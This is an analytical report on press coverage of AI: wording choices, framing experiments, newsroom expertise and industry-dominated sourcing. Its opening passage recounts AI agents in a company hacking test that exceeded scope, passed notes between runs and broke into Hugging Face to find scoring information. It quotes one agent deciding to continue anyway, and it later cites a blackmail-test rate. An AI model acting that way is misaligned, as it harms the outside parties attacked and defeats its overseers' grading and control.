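Anybody can follow this account, and each step explains the next. Readers also learn from it that agents facing another impossible task might behave the same way. Some of the account has direct support. METR found text in which an agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the test's intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

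But in this version OpenAI only hands out grades. The word "wanted" also attributes a motive to the agents that their text alone cannot establish, and a writer who attributes one motive can easily go on to attribute more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a popular account in which the agents formed three successive "civilizations". Wright (2026), in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, compared them to a series of miniature Macedonias. Hurley lists other phrases that readers objected to, including a description of agents becoming "giddy with excitement". Anil Seth, a leading consciousness researcher, called the account "dangerously misleading" but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. "Civilizations" also suggests many different characters, although according to Salvaggio about 95 per cent of the agents were runs of the same model.

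A mechanical version avoids all this:

> A language model ran many times on a set of test problems. It produced commands that created files, and the names of those files became input for later runs. Some of those runs produced commands that gave access to Hugging Face's computers.

An editor could check every statement in this version against the computer logs, and nothing in it implies a mind. But it gives no indication of why the commands led to Hugging Face rather than anywhere else, or what might happen next time. It also no longer mentions OpenAI. A reporter has to add the people responsible separately, though supporters of the AP's rule sometimes write as if removing the mental words will reveal them.

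A functional version, which describes what the system did and names the company, could draw on Salvaggio's account:

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their safety mechanisms and set some problems that no model had ever solved. The models exploited a flaw in the software that fetched files for them, used it to exchange notes, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information about how OpenAI scored the test.

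This version comes closest to what the AP asked for, and it is the best of the three for most news stories. But it is longer, at 59 words compared with 35 for the mental version. Because it puts OpenAI's decisions first, readers might think the company ordered the attack or saw it coming, so a reporter should add that the attack went beyond what the test was meant to cover. The words "in search of" still describe a goal, because the story wouldn't make sense without one. A reporter can also quote what the agents wrote and let readers decide what it shows about them.

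A headline can avoid mental verbs without getting much longer. "OpenAI models break into Hugging Face during company test" contains none, names the company, and is about as short as a headline with "rogue" in it. Figures of speech are difficult to avoid entirely, though. Salvaggio calls the models "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash'", which compares them to dogs.

### The trouble with "hallucinate"

Journalists and engineers commonly say a model "hallucinates" when it presents false information as true. In August 2026, a Bluesky user asked the AP to ban the word as "inaccurate" and "industry-friendly". PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reported that the AP seemed unlikely to change its position yet but open to discussing it.

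Critics are right to call "hallucinate" inaccurate. It means to perceive something that is not there, and as Bender and Inie point out, a chatbot does not perceive anything. The word may also suit the industry, because it makes a product defect sound like a medical symptom.

Finding a replacement for "hallucinate" is harder. Bender and Inie propose "undesirable output", and explain that a model produces true and false sentences in the same way, so only the people reading them can tell the difference. The explanation is worth passing on to readers, but the phrase is too vague, because an accurate recipe for nerve gas is also undesirable output. The person who wrote to the AP preferred "fabrications", which is clearer but suggests an intention to deceive, and so makes the machine sound more human than "hallucinate" does. Reporters can usually avoid the choice by describing the error itself,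 such as by writing that the chatbot cited a court case that does not exist.

### Whether the words change what readers believe

Much of this dispute assumes that wording affects what readers come to believe, and the experiments support that only in part.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to ordinary news reading. They gave people in the United States seven or eight pages of published material about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about topics such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could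 lose control of it, and whether safety testing works.

The wording made little difference. With both technologies combined, the data favoured "no meaningful effect" on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. But a separate group that read articles warning of catastrophe came to think worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. On this evidence, an editor worried about misleading readers should spend more time on an article's claims than on its verbs.

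Supporters of the AP's rule can still defend it. For the articles about language models alone, the results were inconclusive on two of the beliefs that most concern them, blaming the AI itself and loss of control. Even the frightening articles barely changed people's views on the responsibility of users and developers, so perhaps no single reading session could have. Hou and colleagues also caution that small effects might build up in people who constantly encounter such language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, likewise calls for controlled and long-term research.

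Bender and Inie had already helped to run an experiment whose results went against their own side of the dispute. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of invented products, one described in human terms and the other not, and asked which they would trust. Overall, people did not place more trust in the products described in human terms. There was a partial exception in the first round, where products described as thinking or knowing received between 54 and 64 per cent of the choices about personal trust, depending on the product.

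Wording seems to matter more when people judge a particular event. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) wrote a story in which "Dr. AI" gave dangerous health advice. Whether the story presented Dr. AI as an agent or as an instrument affected how much responsibility readers assigned to it and to its creators. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* found that people gave an art-making system more responsibility when the researchers described it as an artist than when they described it as a tool. In *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, perceiving a mind in an AI led people to blame it more, but the researchers had named the AI Tony and described it as a fun-loving guy who plays the guitar, which is more humanlike than the descriptions in most news stories.

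These results suggest that the AP's advice is most useful in stories about a specific harm, which are also the stories most likely to contain the word "rogue".

People who blame an AI for harm may still blame the company that built it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people who saw an AI as playing the leading part in causing harm were still inclined to hold its developers causally responsible. Because a court cannot collect damages from a language model, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide the blame for an incident, then to divide it again with the AI removed from the list. One juror reasoned that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", which would leave the company paying for only part of what its system did. Companies generally cannot escape liability for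 an employee's mistake by saying that the employee made the decision. If courts treated AI the same way, calling a system autonomous would not help a company in a lawsuit.

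## How many reporters cover AI and what they know

Practice makes it easier to work out what a blackmail rate is a percentage of, or whether "wants" is a fair verb. Few reporters write about AI often enough to get much practice. Hashim estimated in early 2025 that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time, and roughly 100 part-time. The New York Times newsroom alone has more than 100 times as many journalists as that full-time group, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Newsroom Hits Record 2,300 Journalists* (2026).

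### How good the estimate is

Hashim's numbers are rough. A colleague at Tarbell published them in *The Case for Journalism on AI*, which encouraged people to apply for the organisation's fellowship, and did not explain how Hashim had arrived at them. The count left out Tarbell's own fellows. Tarbell's staff know the field well, but the organisation trains AI journalists, so it has a reason to stress the shortage.

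The number also depends on what counts as covering AI. In 2024 the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries for a study by Fermiano and Goerg, *From Hype to Reality*. Half of them had written at least one story about AI. If one story were enough, the worldwide total would be many thousands, so Hashim must have meant people who cover AI regularly. An English-speaking organisation could easily overlook some of those too. Kuai (2025), in *Navigating the AI Hype*, mentions independent Chinese channels that follow AI more consistently than the mainstream journalists she interviewed.

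Nobody appears to have published a newer count, but the beat has probably grown. Sánchez, Rose and colleagues reported in *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough* (2026) that the American broadcaster NPR had a team covering AI by October 2026, and that the team found it hard to keep up. Talking Biz News, which published *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*, also carried a notice for a senior AI reporter at TechCrunch. Even if the full-time group were now five times as large, it would have only 100 people worldwide, and most stories about AI would still come from reporters with another beat.

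Job titles are a poor guide to how many reporters cover AI. Digiday lists Madhumita Murgia, the Financial Times' first AI editor, in the same wave of appointments as Zach Seward, editorial director of AI initiatives at the New York Times. Murgia covers AI as a subject, while Seward oversees how his newsroom uses it.

### Using AI and reporting on it

Surveys of journalists' skills can cause the same confusion, because most measure how journalists use AI tools. The one with the best sample is Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher's *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (2025), which covers 1,004 journalists and is broadly representative of the profession in Britain. In late 2024, 56 per cent of them used AI at work at least once a week, most often to transcribe interviews, translate or check grammar.

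These figures don't show whether any of those journalists could report on AI safety, because using AI doesn't by itself teach someone to judge its safety. Thurman and colleagues found that journalists who knew more about AI were more concerned about what it might do to trust and accuracy in journalism, while those who used it daily were considerably less concerned.

Mayhew (2026), in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*, reports that 61 per cent of respondents to the Future Newsrooms Study 2026 named a lack of technical skills or AI expertise as a barrier to adopting AI in the newsroom. The figure is easy to mistake for a measure of how well journalists can cover AI. The 448 respondents, from 86 countries, were mostly senior editors and executives, so they were largely describing other people's skills. FT Strategies, which produced the study with the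 publishers' association WAN-IFRA, also sells advice on AI strategy, and Mayhew's article was partner content made with the firm.

Some newsrooms look much stronger. In an informal survey, Wall Street Journal staff rated their own skill with AI tools as intermediate or above (Roush, 2026, *WSJ staff ranks themselves high in AI usage*).

Cifliku and Heuer (2026), in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, interviewed 21 local journalists in Germany about data work and AI tools. The journalists mainly used AI for help with text and had a limited idea of what else it could do. These findings are about using AI, but some earlier research that the paper cites is relevant to reporting on it. Journalists often receive statistics already analysed, in a press release or an academic study, so they rarely evaluate the numbers themselves. A reporter with that habit will probably accept a developer's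 figure without checking it. The paper also cites a 2017 report, based on a survey of more than 2,700 journalists, in which only 5 per cent of news workers had a technology degree.

Using AI tools may still help a little, since other studies suggest that journalists familiar with AI have more realistic expectations of it.

### What is known about reporting skills

The Pulitzer Center did ask about covering AI. Its 90 respondents chose the main barriers to in-depth reporting on AI and its effects on society:

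| Barrier | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| Lack of training in AI accountability reporting | 53% |
| Lack of understanding of basic AI concepts | 51% |
| Perceived complexity of the topic | 40% |
| Lack of newsroom awareness or support | 39% |
| Difficulty getting data or sources | 34% |
| Too few local examples to learn from | 30% |
| Lack of audience interest or awareness | 18% |
| Too much AI hype | 18% |

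The question was about barriers facing journalists in the respondent's region, so people were mostly judging their colleagues. The result therefore doesn't show that half of journalists don't understand basic AI concepts. Respondents had also volunteered for the survey, and Fermiano and Goerg warn that they may be better informed about AI than most. The regional results are even less reliable, because only seven respondents were from South America.

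Training ranks first in the table, which seems to support the view that reporters mainly lack technical fluency, but money does not seem to have been among the options. One respondent wrote it in. The survey therefore doesn't show whether journalists think a course would help more than a bigger budget. The Pulitzer Center, which runs courses on covering AI, had planned the research to guide its own programme.

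Sixty-one per cent of the respondents could not name a leading journalist covering AI in their region. If as few reporters cover AI as Hashim thinks, many of the respondents' regions may not have had one.

Kuai interviewed 18 journalists in China between February and September 2024, only two of whom had technology as their main beat. Many equated AI with chatbots and other systems that generate text or images. They learned about AI while reporting on cars, finance or the cultural industries, and usually wrote about it when there was an event to cover, such as a product launch. One thought journalists did not need to understand the algorithms behind AI, but that if there were 100 AI tools, they should be able to use all 100.

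Another interviewee had heard some experts at a forum argue that AI was nowhere near human thinking and others argue that it urgently needed safety rules. This journalist could not tell who was right and said the newsroom might leave out some of the views, especially any that seemed radical or possibly false. Journalists who don't know enough to judge a safety warning can therefore keep it out of the news without deciding that it is wrong. Kuai's interviewees also worked under political pressure to present AI favourably, so better training alone might not have changed what they published.

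Nobody appears to have tested reporters' knowledge of AI directly. Kuai came fairly close by asking her interviewees to define "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm", but she wanted to know how they imagined the technology and did not grade their answers. *Briefing #1* (2025), a research review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), cites work suggesting that journalists may lack the expertise to verify claims about AI. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on what "AI literacy" should include, even for the general public, and still need validated ways to measure it.

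Experts testing reporters' knowledge of AI would certainly disagree about some of the answers, so a reporter could pass one expert's test and fail another's. Fermiano and Goerg interviewed 12 experts, who worked mostly on digital rights, ethics and policy. Some of them listed a focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, among journalists' misconceptions. Hashim, by contrast, thinks newsrooms don't take the most powerful future systems seriously enough.

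Much of what a reporter needs to know about AI is fairly uncontroversial, and a researcher could test for it. They could give a sample of journalists the pages on the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test and ask what the 84 per cent was a percentage of, and whether it described ordinary use. The experiment would be cheap, and we would learn more from it than from another survey of which journalists use AI for transcription. For now, the evidence that reporters lack technical fluency is mainly their own opinions, their colleagues' opinions and mistakes in published stories.

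### Why newsrooms have so few specialists

Many newsrooms are shrinking. Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for policies to support community journalism, told the US Senate that the number of reporters had fallen by 75 per cent in 20 years. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the Associated Press was offering buyouts to newspaper journalists, although it had doubled its American video staff since 2022.

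The decline is uneven, though. The New York Times newsroom has grown by half in a decade, and *The Case for Journalism on AI* describes AI as one of the few subjects newsrooms want to cover more. The new specialists are likely to work for large national outlets and technology publications. Elsewhere, AI becomes an extra duty for reporters who already cover schools, courts or business. In Muck Rack's 2026 report on the news industry, 62 per cent of journalists said their responsibilities had expanded.

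Those generalists get little training in AI and have little time to study it. Only 32 per cent of the British journalists said that their main outlet offered training on AI technologies, and Mayhew reports that 61 per cent of newsrooms in the global study had no formal training in new skills of any kind. A technology reporter told Kuai that deadlines kept getting shorter and that journalists had to produce many pieces one after another. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date faster than a court reporter's understanding of bail. Someone who last looked closely at language models in 2024 would have missed most of what is now known about models recognising when they are being tested.

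Hiring someone who already understands AI is expensive. Muck Rack found that nearly half of full-time journalists earn between $40,000 and $70,000 a year, and an experienced engineer at a large AI company can earn several times as much. Axios (2025) pointed out that news companies usually can't match what technology firms spend on technical experts.

When news companies do pay for AI expertise, they often want help with tools. The Washington Post's chief AI officer leads product development, according to Digiday. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* (2026) describes an eight-person AI team at The New York Times that helps reporters get through huge collections of documents and builds software for the newsroom. This makes commercial sense because software that searches thousands of files can help every desk, and managers can measure the hours it saves. A specialist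 who reads system cards mostly prevents mistakes and sometimes talks an editor out of an exciting story. Readers never see the prevented mistakes, so it is hard to show that the specialist was worth the salary.

### Reporters who learned on the job

If technical training were essential, reporters without it should seldom do important work on AI. Several have.

*How to report effectively on artificial intelligence* (Sivadas and Argoub, 2021) includes Karen Hao's account of how she learned to cover AI. Hao, the first journalist to profile OpenAI, watched YouTube videos on basics such as training neural networks, and in her first few months she read five to ten research papers a week. She also phoned researchers to ask about their findings, then explained the findings back in her own words so that they could correct her. Even with a mechanical engineering degree from the Massachusetts Institute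 of Technology, she had to learn about AI from the beginning.

Other reporters have relied much less on technical knowledge. At a conference described in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism said she finds stories by cultivating sources among the industry's lowest-paid workers, such as data labelers. These workers may be readier to talk than better-paid colleagues, and reporters often forget about them. McIntyre also thinks jargon scares non-experts away from the subject, which benefits technology companies. Billy Perrigo of TIME won the Orwell Prize for an investigation of Facebook's content moderation operation in Africa. Vox needed sources willing to talk and a reporter able to read a contract to expose secrecy agreements at OpenAI, which the company promptly changed.

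Some stories require technical skill and can't be reported through sources alone. Leon Yin of Bloomberg News builds datasets and audits algorithms, and lawmakers have repeatedly cited his measurements of how Google and Amazon favour their own products.

Famous successes are weak evidence about reporters in general, because nobody has counted the untrained reporters who tried similar work and got it wrong. Most of these investigations were also about how companies behaved. They show that a reporter can hold an AI developer to account without technical training, but Hao's example is more relevant to judging an evaluation, which is a different job. She recommends asking about any study, among other things, how many experiments the researchers ran, what data they used and what they assumed at the start. A reporter can ask these questions without being able to write code, but needs some background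 to notice a poor answer.

Cutts (2026), in *AI is Changing Science*, advises science journalists to learn the basic principles and weaknesses of the various technologies called AI, but adds that knowing their own beat well helps them see through hype. For example, a health reporter who has covered drug trials already knows to ask what the comparison group was, but may not think to ask whether a language model recognised that it was being tested.

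Hao could read papers for months because AI was her whole beat. A local reporter who covers AI one day and a school board meeting the next can't do that, but could still phone a researcher who wasn't involved in the study and explain the result back to them before filing.

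## How deadlines and sources shape AI coverage

Suppose an AI company releases a model at 9 a.m., with a two-page blog post and a 200-page system card. An editor wants a story by noon. The reporter can read the blog post properly and search the system card for words like "deception", but can't read the whole card, let alone find out whether the tests were any good. Someone at the company will talk at once, because the company has spent weeks preparing for the release. A professor who studies such tests is teaching until 2 p.m. and hasn't read the system card either.

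When a company releases a model, a reporter quotes the company, an editor cuts the story to length, and somebody writes a headline. A week later another company releases one. By then the first company's claims are old news, so hardly anyone checks whether they held up.

Everyone in this example did their job honestly, but the company picked the day and supplied both the evidence and the person who explained it. The reporter had three hours to find anything else.

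More time doesn't always help. Smith, Nevarez and Zhu (2020), in *Disseminating Research News in HCI*, interviewed 12 researchers who study how people use computers, and all 12 had a complaint about at least one news story. One researcher's university issued a press release that wrongly named the US Department of Defense as a funder, then corrected it. A reporter called about the funding, heard that no money had come from the department, and published the error anyway. Another researcher found, among many other things, that children want their parents to ask before posting about them. A blog ran this as "Kids Wish Parents Would Shut the Hell Up on Social Media." The researcher found the headline funny because it was technically true. Smith and colleagues did not interview any journalists, who might have told these stories differently.

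### News led by industry

Researchers study the resulting coverage through content analysis, labeling a sample of articles by fixed rules and counting what they contain. The early studies found that companies dominated the news about AI.

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The products included running shoes and sex robots, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The outlets rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problem at hand. Elon Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles.

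The press release for this study slightly changed one of its findings. In Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, one of the researchers explains that 33 per cent of the unique sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The press release said that 33 per cent of articles were "based on industry sources", which is a different measure because an article can quote one executive and three critics.

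Nielsen also describes a review of 30 studies, in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found that coverage of AI had grown quickly and was mostly positive, with an emphasis on economics. Researchers in Canada found that newspapers there treated AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics. Many people in the technology industry, however, complain to Nielsen of relentless stories about killer robots. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented such stories too, but in most of the research they are the exception. As Nielsen points out, these studies generally predate the surge of interest in generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), so they are now best read as a record of earlier coverage.

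Companies still supplied most of the quotations in at least one newspaper after ChatGPT appeared. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The newspaper called people from companies "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", implying that universities were outside the field.

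There is reason for some caution about the 67 per cent figure. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and one of them was about a lawsuit that the social media company X had brought against a group studying online hate, which is barely an AI story. Reporters can also quote executives without believing them. A reporter who exposes a company's misconduct, for example, has to ask the company for comment, and a count of quotations would include the reply as another industry voice.

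A few companies and people get most of the attention. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) examines 12,000 articles from 2025. OpenAI received 22 per cent of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic 4 per cent, while Sam Altman received a third of the coverage of AI leaders. Carma sells media monitoring, so it has an interest in persuading companies that these figures matter.

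### Signs of a more cautious press

Several newer studies describe a more sceptical press. For *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen had three graduate students code 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Benefits of AI dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. Few articles contained grand promises, and more described AI falling short of earlier promises. In 2021, for example, the New York Times asked what had happened to IBM's Watson and called it "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris".

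The study's articles ran from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so its publication date makes the coverage seem more recent than it is. The overall figures also depend heavily on the Wall Street Journal, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles and was much more positive than the other two newspapers. The balance reverses in the remaining 108 articles, where costs dominated in 46 per cent and benefits in 34 per cent.

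Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether the people quoted were invested in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers as invested if they were describing their own system, so quoting a professor doesn't guarantee an independent view.

| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Benefits dominated | Costs dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
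| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No one invested in the product | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Calling a critic may partly explain why a story is more critical, but the subject could determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company and has good news to report, while a reporter covering a wrongful arrest calls the victim's lawyer. Reporters can also raise doubts without quoting a critic. When the New York Times quoted only invested people, it still emphasised costs 38 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent at the Wall Street Journal.

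*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) used the same method to compare coverage in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The study used software to search 5,846 articles from 18 free English-language news sites for language about subjects such as risk, crime, weapons and deception. The share of articles containing such language rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

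The share of articles with danger-related language rose fairly modestly. But the average number of AI articles in the sample rose from 132 a month to 842, so the number with danger-related language rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Readers did see many more warnings in early 2023, mostly because the sites published more AI news of every kind.

Software can't easily tell an article about AI committing fraud from one about AI catching it, so two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the change came from specific worries such as email scams and cheating in exams, but vague threats from AI also became about twice as common.

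Experts and political leaders also became more prominent after the launch. The experts may have been a small group. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), which Ryazanov and colleagues cite, found that ten scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space given to AI scholars in Britain and the United States.

Coverage also differs between regions. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 news organisations. Articles from North America were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than articles from China, India and the Middle East.

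Piper and Pearman then asked whether North American journalists were especially worried about AI or just more negative in general. They compared the AI articles with 4,000 others from the same search that weren't mainly about AI. In both groups, the North American articles were more negative than those from elsewhere, and the ones about AI were less negative than the others, at 33 per cent against 41. When the researchers adjusted for sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5 points.

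They conclude that much of the caution reflects the general negativity of North American news. This is plausible, but their method doesn't isolate that negativity well. The published prompts asked the models how each story represented AI, rather than how negative the story was overall, so adjusting for the answers could remove real concern about AI along with the general negativity. The list of cautionary words also included "trust", "fairness" and "transparency", so an article praising a company for its openness might count as cautionary.

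The gap could also come from unusually positive news elsewhere. The Chinese sample included the state-owned China Daily, and the journalists Kuai interviewed in China were under pressure to present AI favourably. However, the remaining gap did not depend on any single outlet, since it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when Piper and Pearman removed each one in turn.

Not all recent coverage is cautious. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies were positive and 32 per cent neutral. A sample of articles about companies adopting AI will contain more good news than one that includes stories about deepfakes and lawsuits.

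*Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between June 2020 and September 2023. They looked beyond whether the tone was positive or negative, and found that the newspapers did not simply hype AI but presented its arrival as inevitable. Coverage can leave readers with the impression that nobody has a choice, whether its tone is excited or frightened. Magalhães thinks presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of large technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology.

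### Which dangers get covered

A negative article about AI may be about a newspaper's copyright lawsuit or a data centre's electricity use rather than AI safety. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy. The newspapers more often attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society than to individuals.

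Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort the harms reported in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the US articles, 37 per cent covered socioeconomic or environmental harms, 31 per cent covered malicious use such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and 20 per cent covered failures and limitations of AI systems. An article could fall into more than one category.

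The 20 per cent, like the other percentages, is a share of only the articles that reported some harm, about 40 per cent of the AI articles the researchers collected, so it isn't the share of all coverage devoted to AI safety. The category also includes chatbots that are merely unreliable and leaves out the use of AI to help make a weapon, which the researchers counted as malicious use.

An outlet's political leaning affected what it covered in articles about system failures. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about weak safeguards and poor reliability, while right-leaning ones concentrated on dangerous capabilities and possible human extinction. Two people who had read plenty about unsafe AI could therefore have quite different dangers in mind.

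The same researchers measured existential risk separately in a larger sample. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, found it in 7.2 per cent of 16,312 articles reporting harms in 27 countries, compared with 50.6 per cent for societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation. The existential-risk articles were about 3 per cent of all 42,853 AI articles they collected.

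This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the press constantly predicts the end of the world, at least for coverage up to October 2024. But the language model's categories often differed from the human coders', and the researchers could not retrieve most paywalled articles. Counting articles also gives a front-page warning the same weight as a brief item that few people saw.

### Why the results differ

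Some of these findings look contradictory until we compare what each group of researchers sampled and counted.

| Study | News sampled | Period | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets | Eight months, published in 2018 | Subjects and sources |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | Costs, benefits, hype and sources |
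| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | Language about danger |
| Piper and Pearman | 12 outlets in four regions | January 2022 to September 2024 | Morals and sentiment |
| Allaham and colleagues | 105 news sites in six countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | Types of harm |
| Barakat | The New York Times | January to March 2024 | People quoted and mentioned |
| Constructive Institute | Danish media | 2025 | Tone towards AI in companies |

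Timing explains part of the difference. The British study covers a period when AI news was often about new gadgets, and Ryazanov and colleagues give good evidence that worry about AI became more common in coverage after ChatGPT. Outlets also differ, even within the same country and year. Benefits dominated in 58 per cent of the Wall Street Journal's articles and 29 per cent of the Washington Post's. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, an analysis of 18,032 articles, found that the use of human-like terms for AI varied more by outlet than by region.

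The largest apparent conflict, between news led by industry and news full of caution, mostly disappears when we separate a story's sources from its tone. For example, Anthropic designed the blackmail test, published the results and explained what they meant. An alarming story based on that material would count as both negative coverage and coverage based on industry sources.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies deliberately flood the public with possible future risks, whereas tobacco executives in 1953 responded to evidence against cigarettes by calling for more research. If so, frightened journalists may depend on the industry as much as enthusiastic ones.

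The comparison with tobacco is weak in one respect, because cigarette companies disputed evidence that their product was dangerous, while AI companies have published some of the best evidence against their own. A company's warning may be true even if it is also good publicity, so reporters can't judge it just by asking who benefits. They have to look at how the company ran the test behind it.

None of these samples includes articles from 2026. The Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation may have changed the tone of the news and the dangers it covers, but nobody can tell from these figures.

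### Exaggeration that starts before the newsroom

These studies measure tone, subjects and sources, but barely examine whether the articles were accurate. A coder recording tone would mark the Jerusalem Post's account of the blackmail research as negative whether or not the newspaper explained the 96 per cent figure correctly. An equal mix of good and bad news wouldn't show that coverage was accurate either.

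Checking accuracy takes much longer, because someone has to compare each article with the research behind it. Researchers did this for science news between the 1970s and the 1990s. Smith and colleagues report estimates that about 20 to 90 per cent of stories contained at least one error. The range is so wide that the researchers must have defined errors very differently.

Health researchers have used a narrower and more useful test, which is whether a press release or news story goes further than the paper it describes. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 British universities issued in 2011, and 668 news stories, with the original papers. For example, a press release would count as exaggerated if it claimed that wine causes cancer when the paper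 reported only that people who drink wine have higher rates of it. Each set of documents took three or four hours to code, or roughly 1,600 hours in all.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
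| Applying animal research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Reporters added some exaggeration of their own, as the last column shows, but a story was far more likely to exaggerate when the university had already done so. A reporter with two hours to write about mice may never open the paper, and will reasonably assume that the university described its own research correctly.

Sumner and colleagues only observed these press releases, so they could not prove that the releases caused the errors. A scientist prone to exaggeration, for instance, might have approved a bold press release and then made the same claims to reporters by phone. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work with press releases from 2014 and 2015, and the pattern mostly held. News stories overstated causal claims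 82 per cent of the time when the release did and 16 per cent when it did not, almost exactly as before. The result for animal research was similar, but the link for advice disappeared. They suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice was at fault, because it could include a sensible reminder not to eat too much chocolate.

There is only weak evidence that exaggeration helps press releases get noticed, though press officers might defend it on those grounds. In the 2011 sample, 57 per cent of press releases that overstated a cause led to at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of those that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Releases that included a caveat about causes did no worse than the rest. However, a Dutch study found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so the question remains open.

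Press offices may be able to make their releases more accurate. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28 per cent in 2014 to 13 per cent in 2015, after the earlier study of health news received wide publicity. The fall could have had other causes, and the researchers could not confirm a matching improvement in the news.

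These percentages come from health research and may not apply to AI. But a reporter covering AI probably depends on the announcement at least as much and has less to check it against. Health researchers could compare each press release with a peer-reviewed paper. When a developer releases a model, it usually writes both the announcement and the system card, and often nobody outside the company has reviewed either before the story runs.

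Comparing a press release with the paper also misses any exaggeration in the paper itself. The Berkeley press office took the word "erodes" from Liu and colleagues, so this method would not have counted it as exaggeration. Exaggeration can begin even earlier, when researchers talk about their work. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) collects examples of developers describing AI in magical or superhuman terms. One is Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who likened the company's AlphaZero program to a chess-playing alien.

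Research on the media can also mislead reporters. Ryazanov and colleagues wrote in their abstract that media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch of ChatGPT, but the monthly average in their results rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over six times as many. A reporter on deadline would probably quote the tenfold figure from the abstract.

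## How a non-specialist can weigh experts who disagree

A reporter who distrusts a press release can call an expert who wasn't involved in the research. But if that expert disagrees with the researchers, the reporter lacks the technical knowledge to judge who is right.

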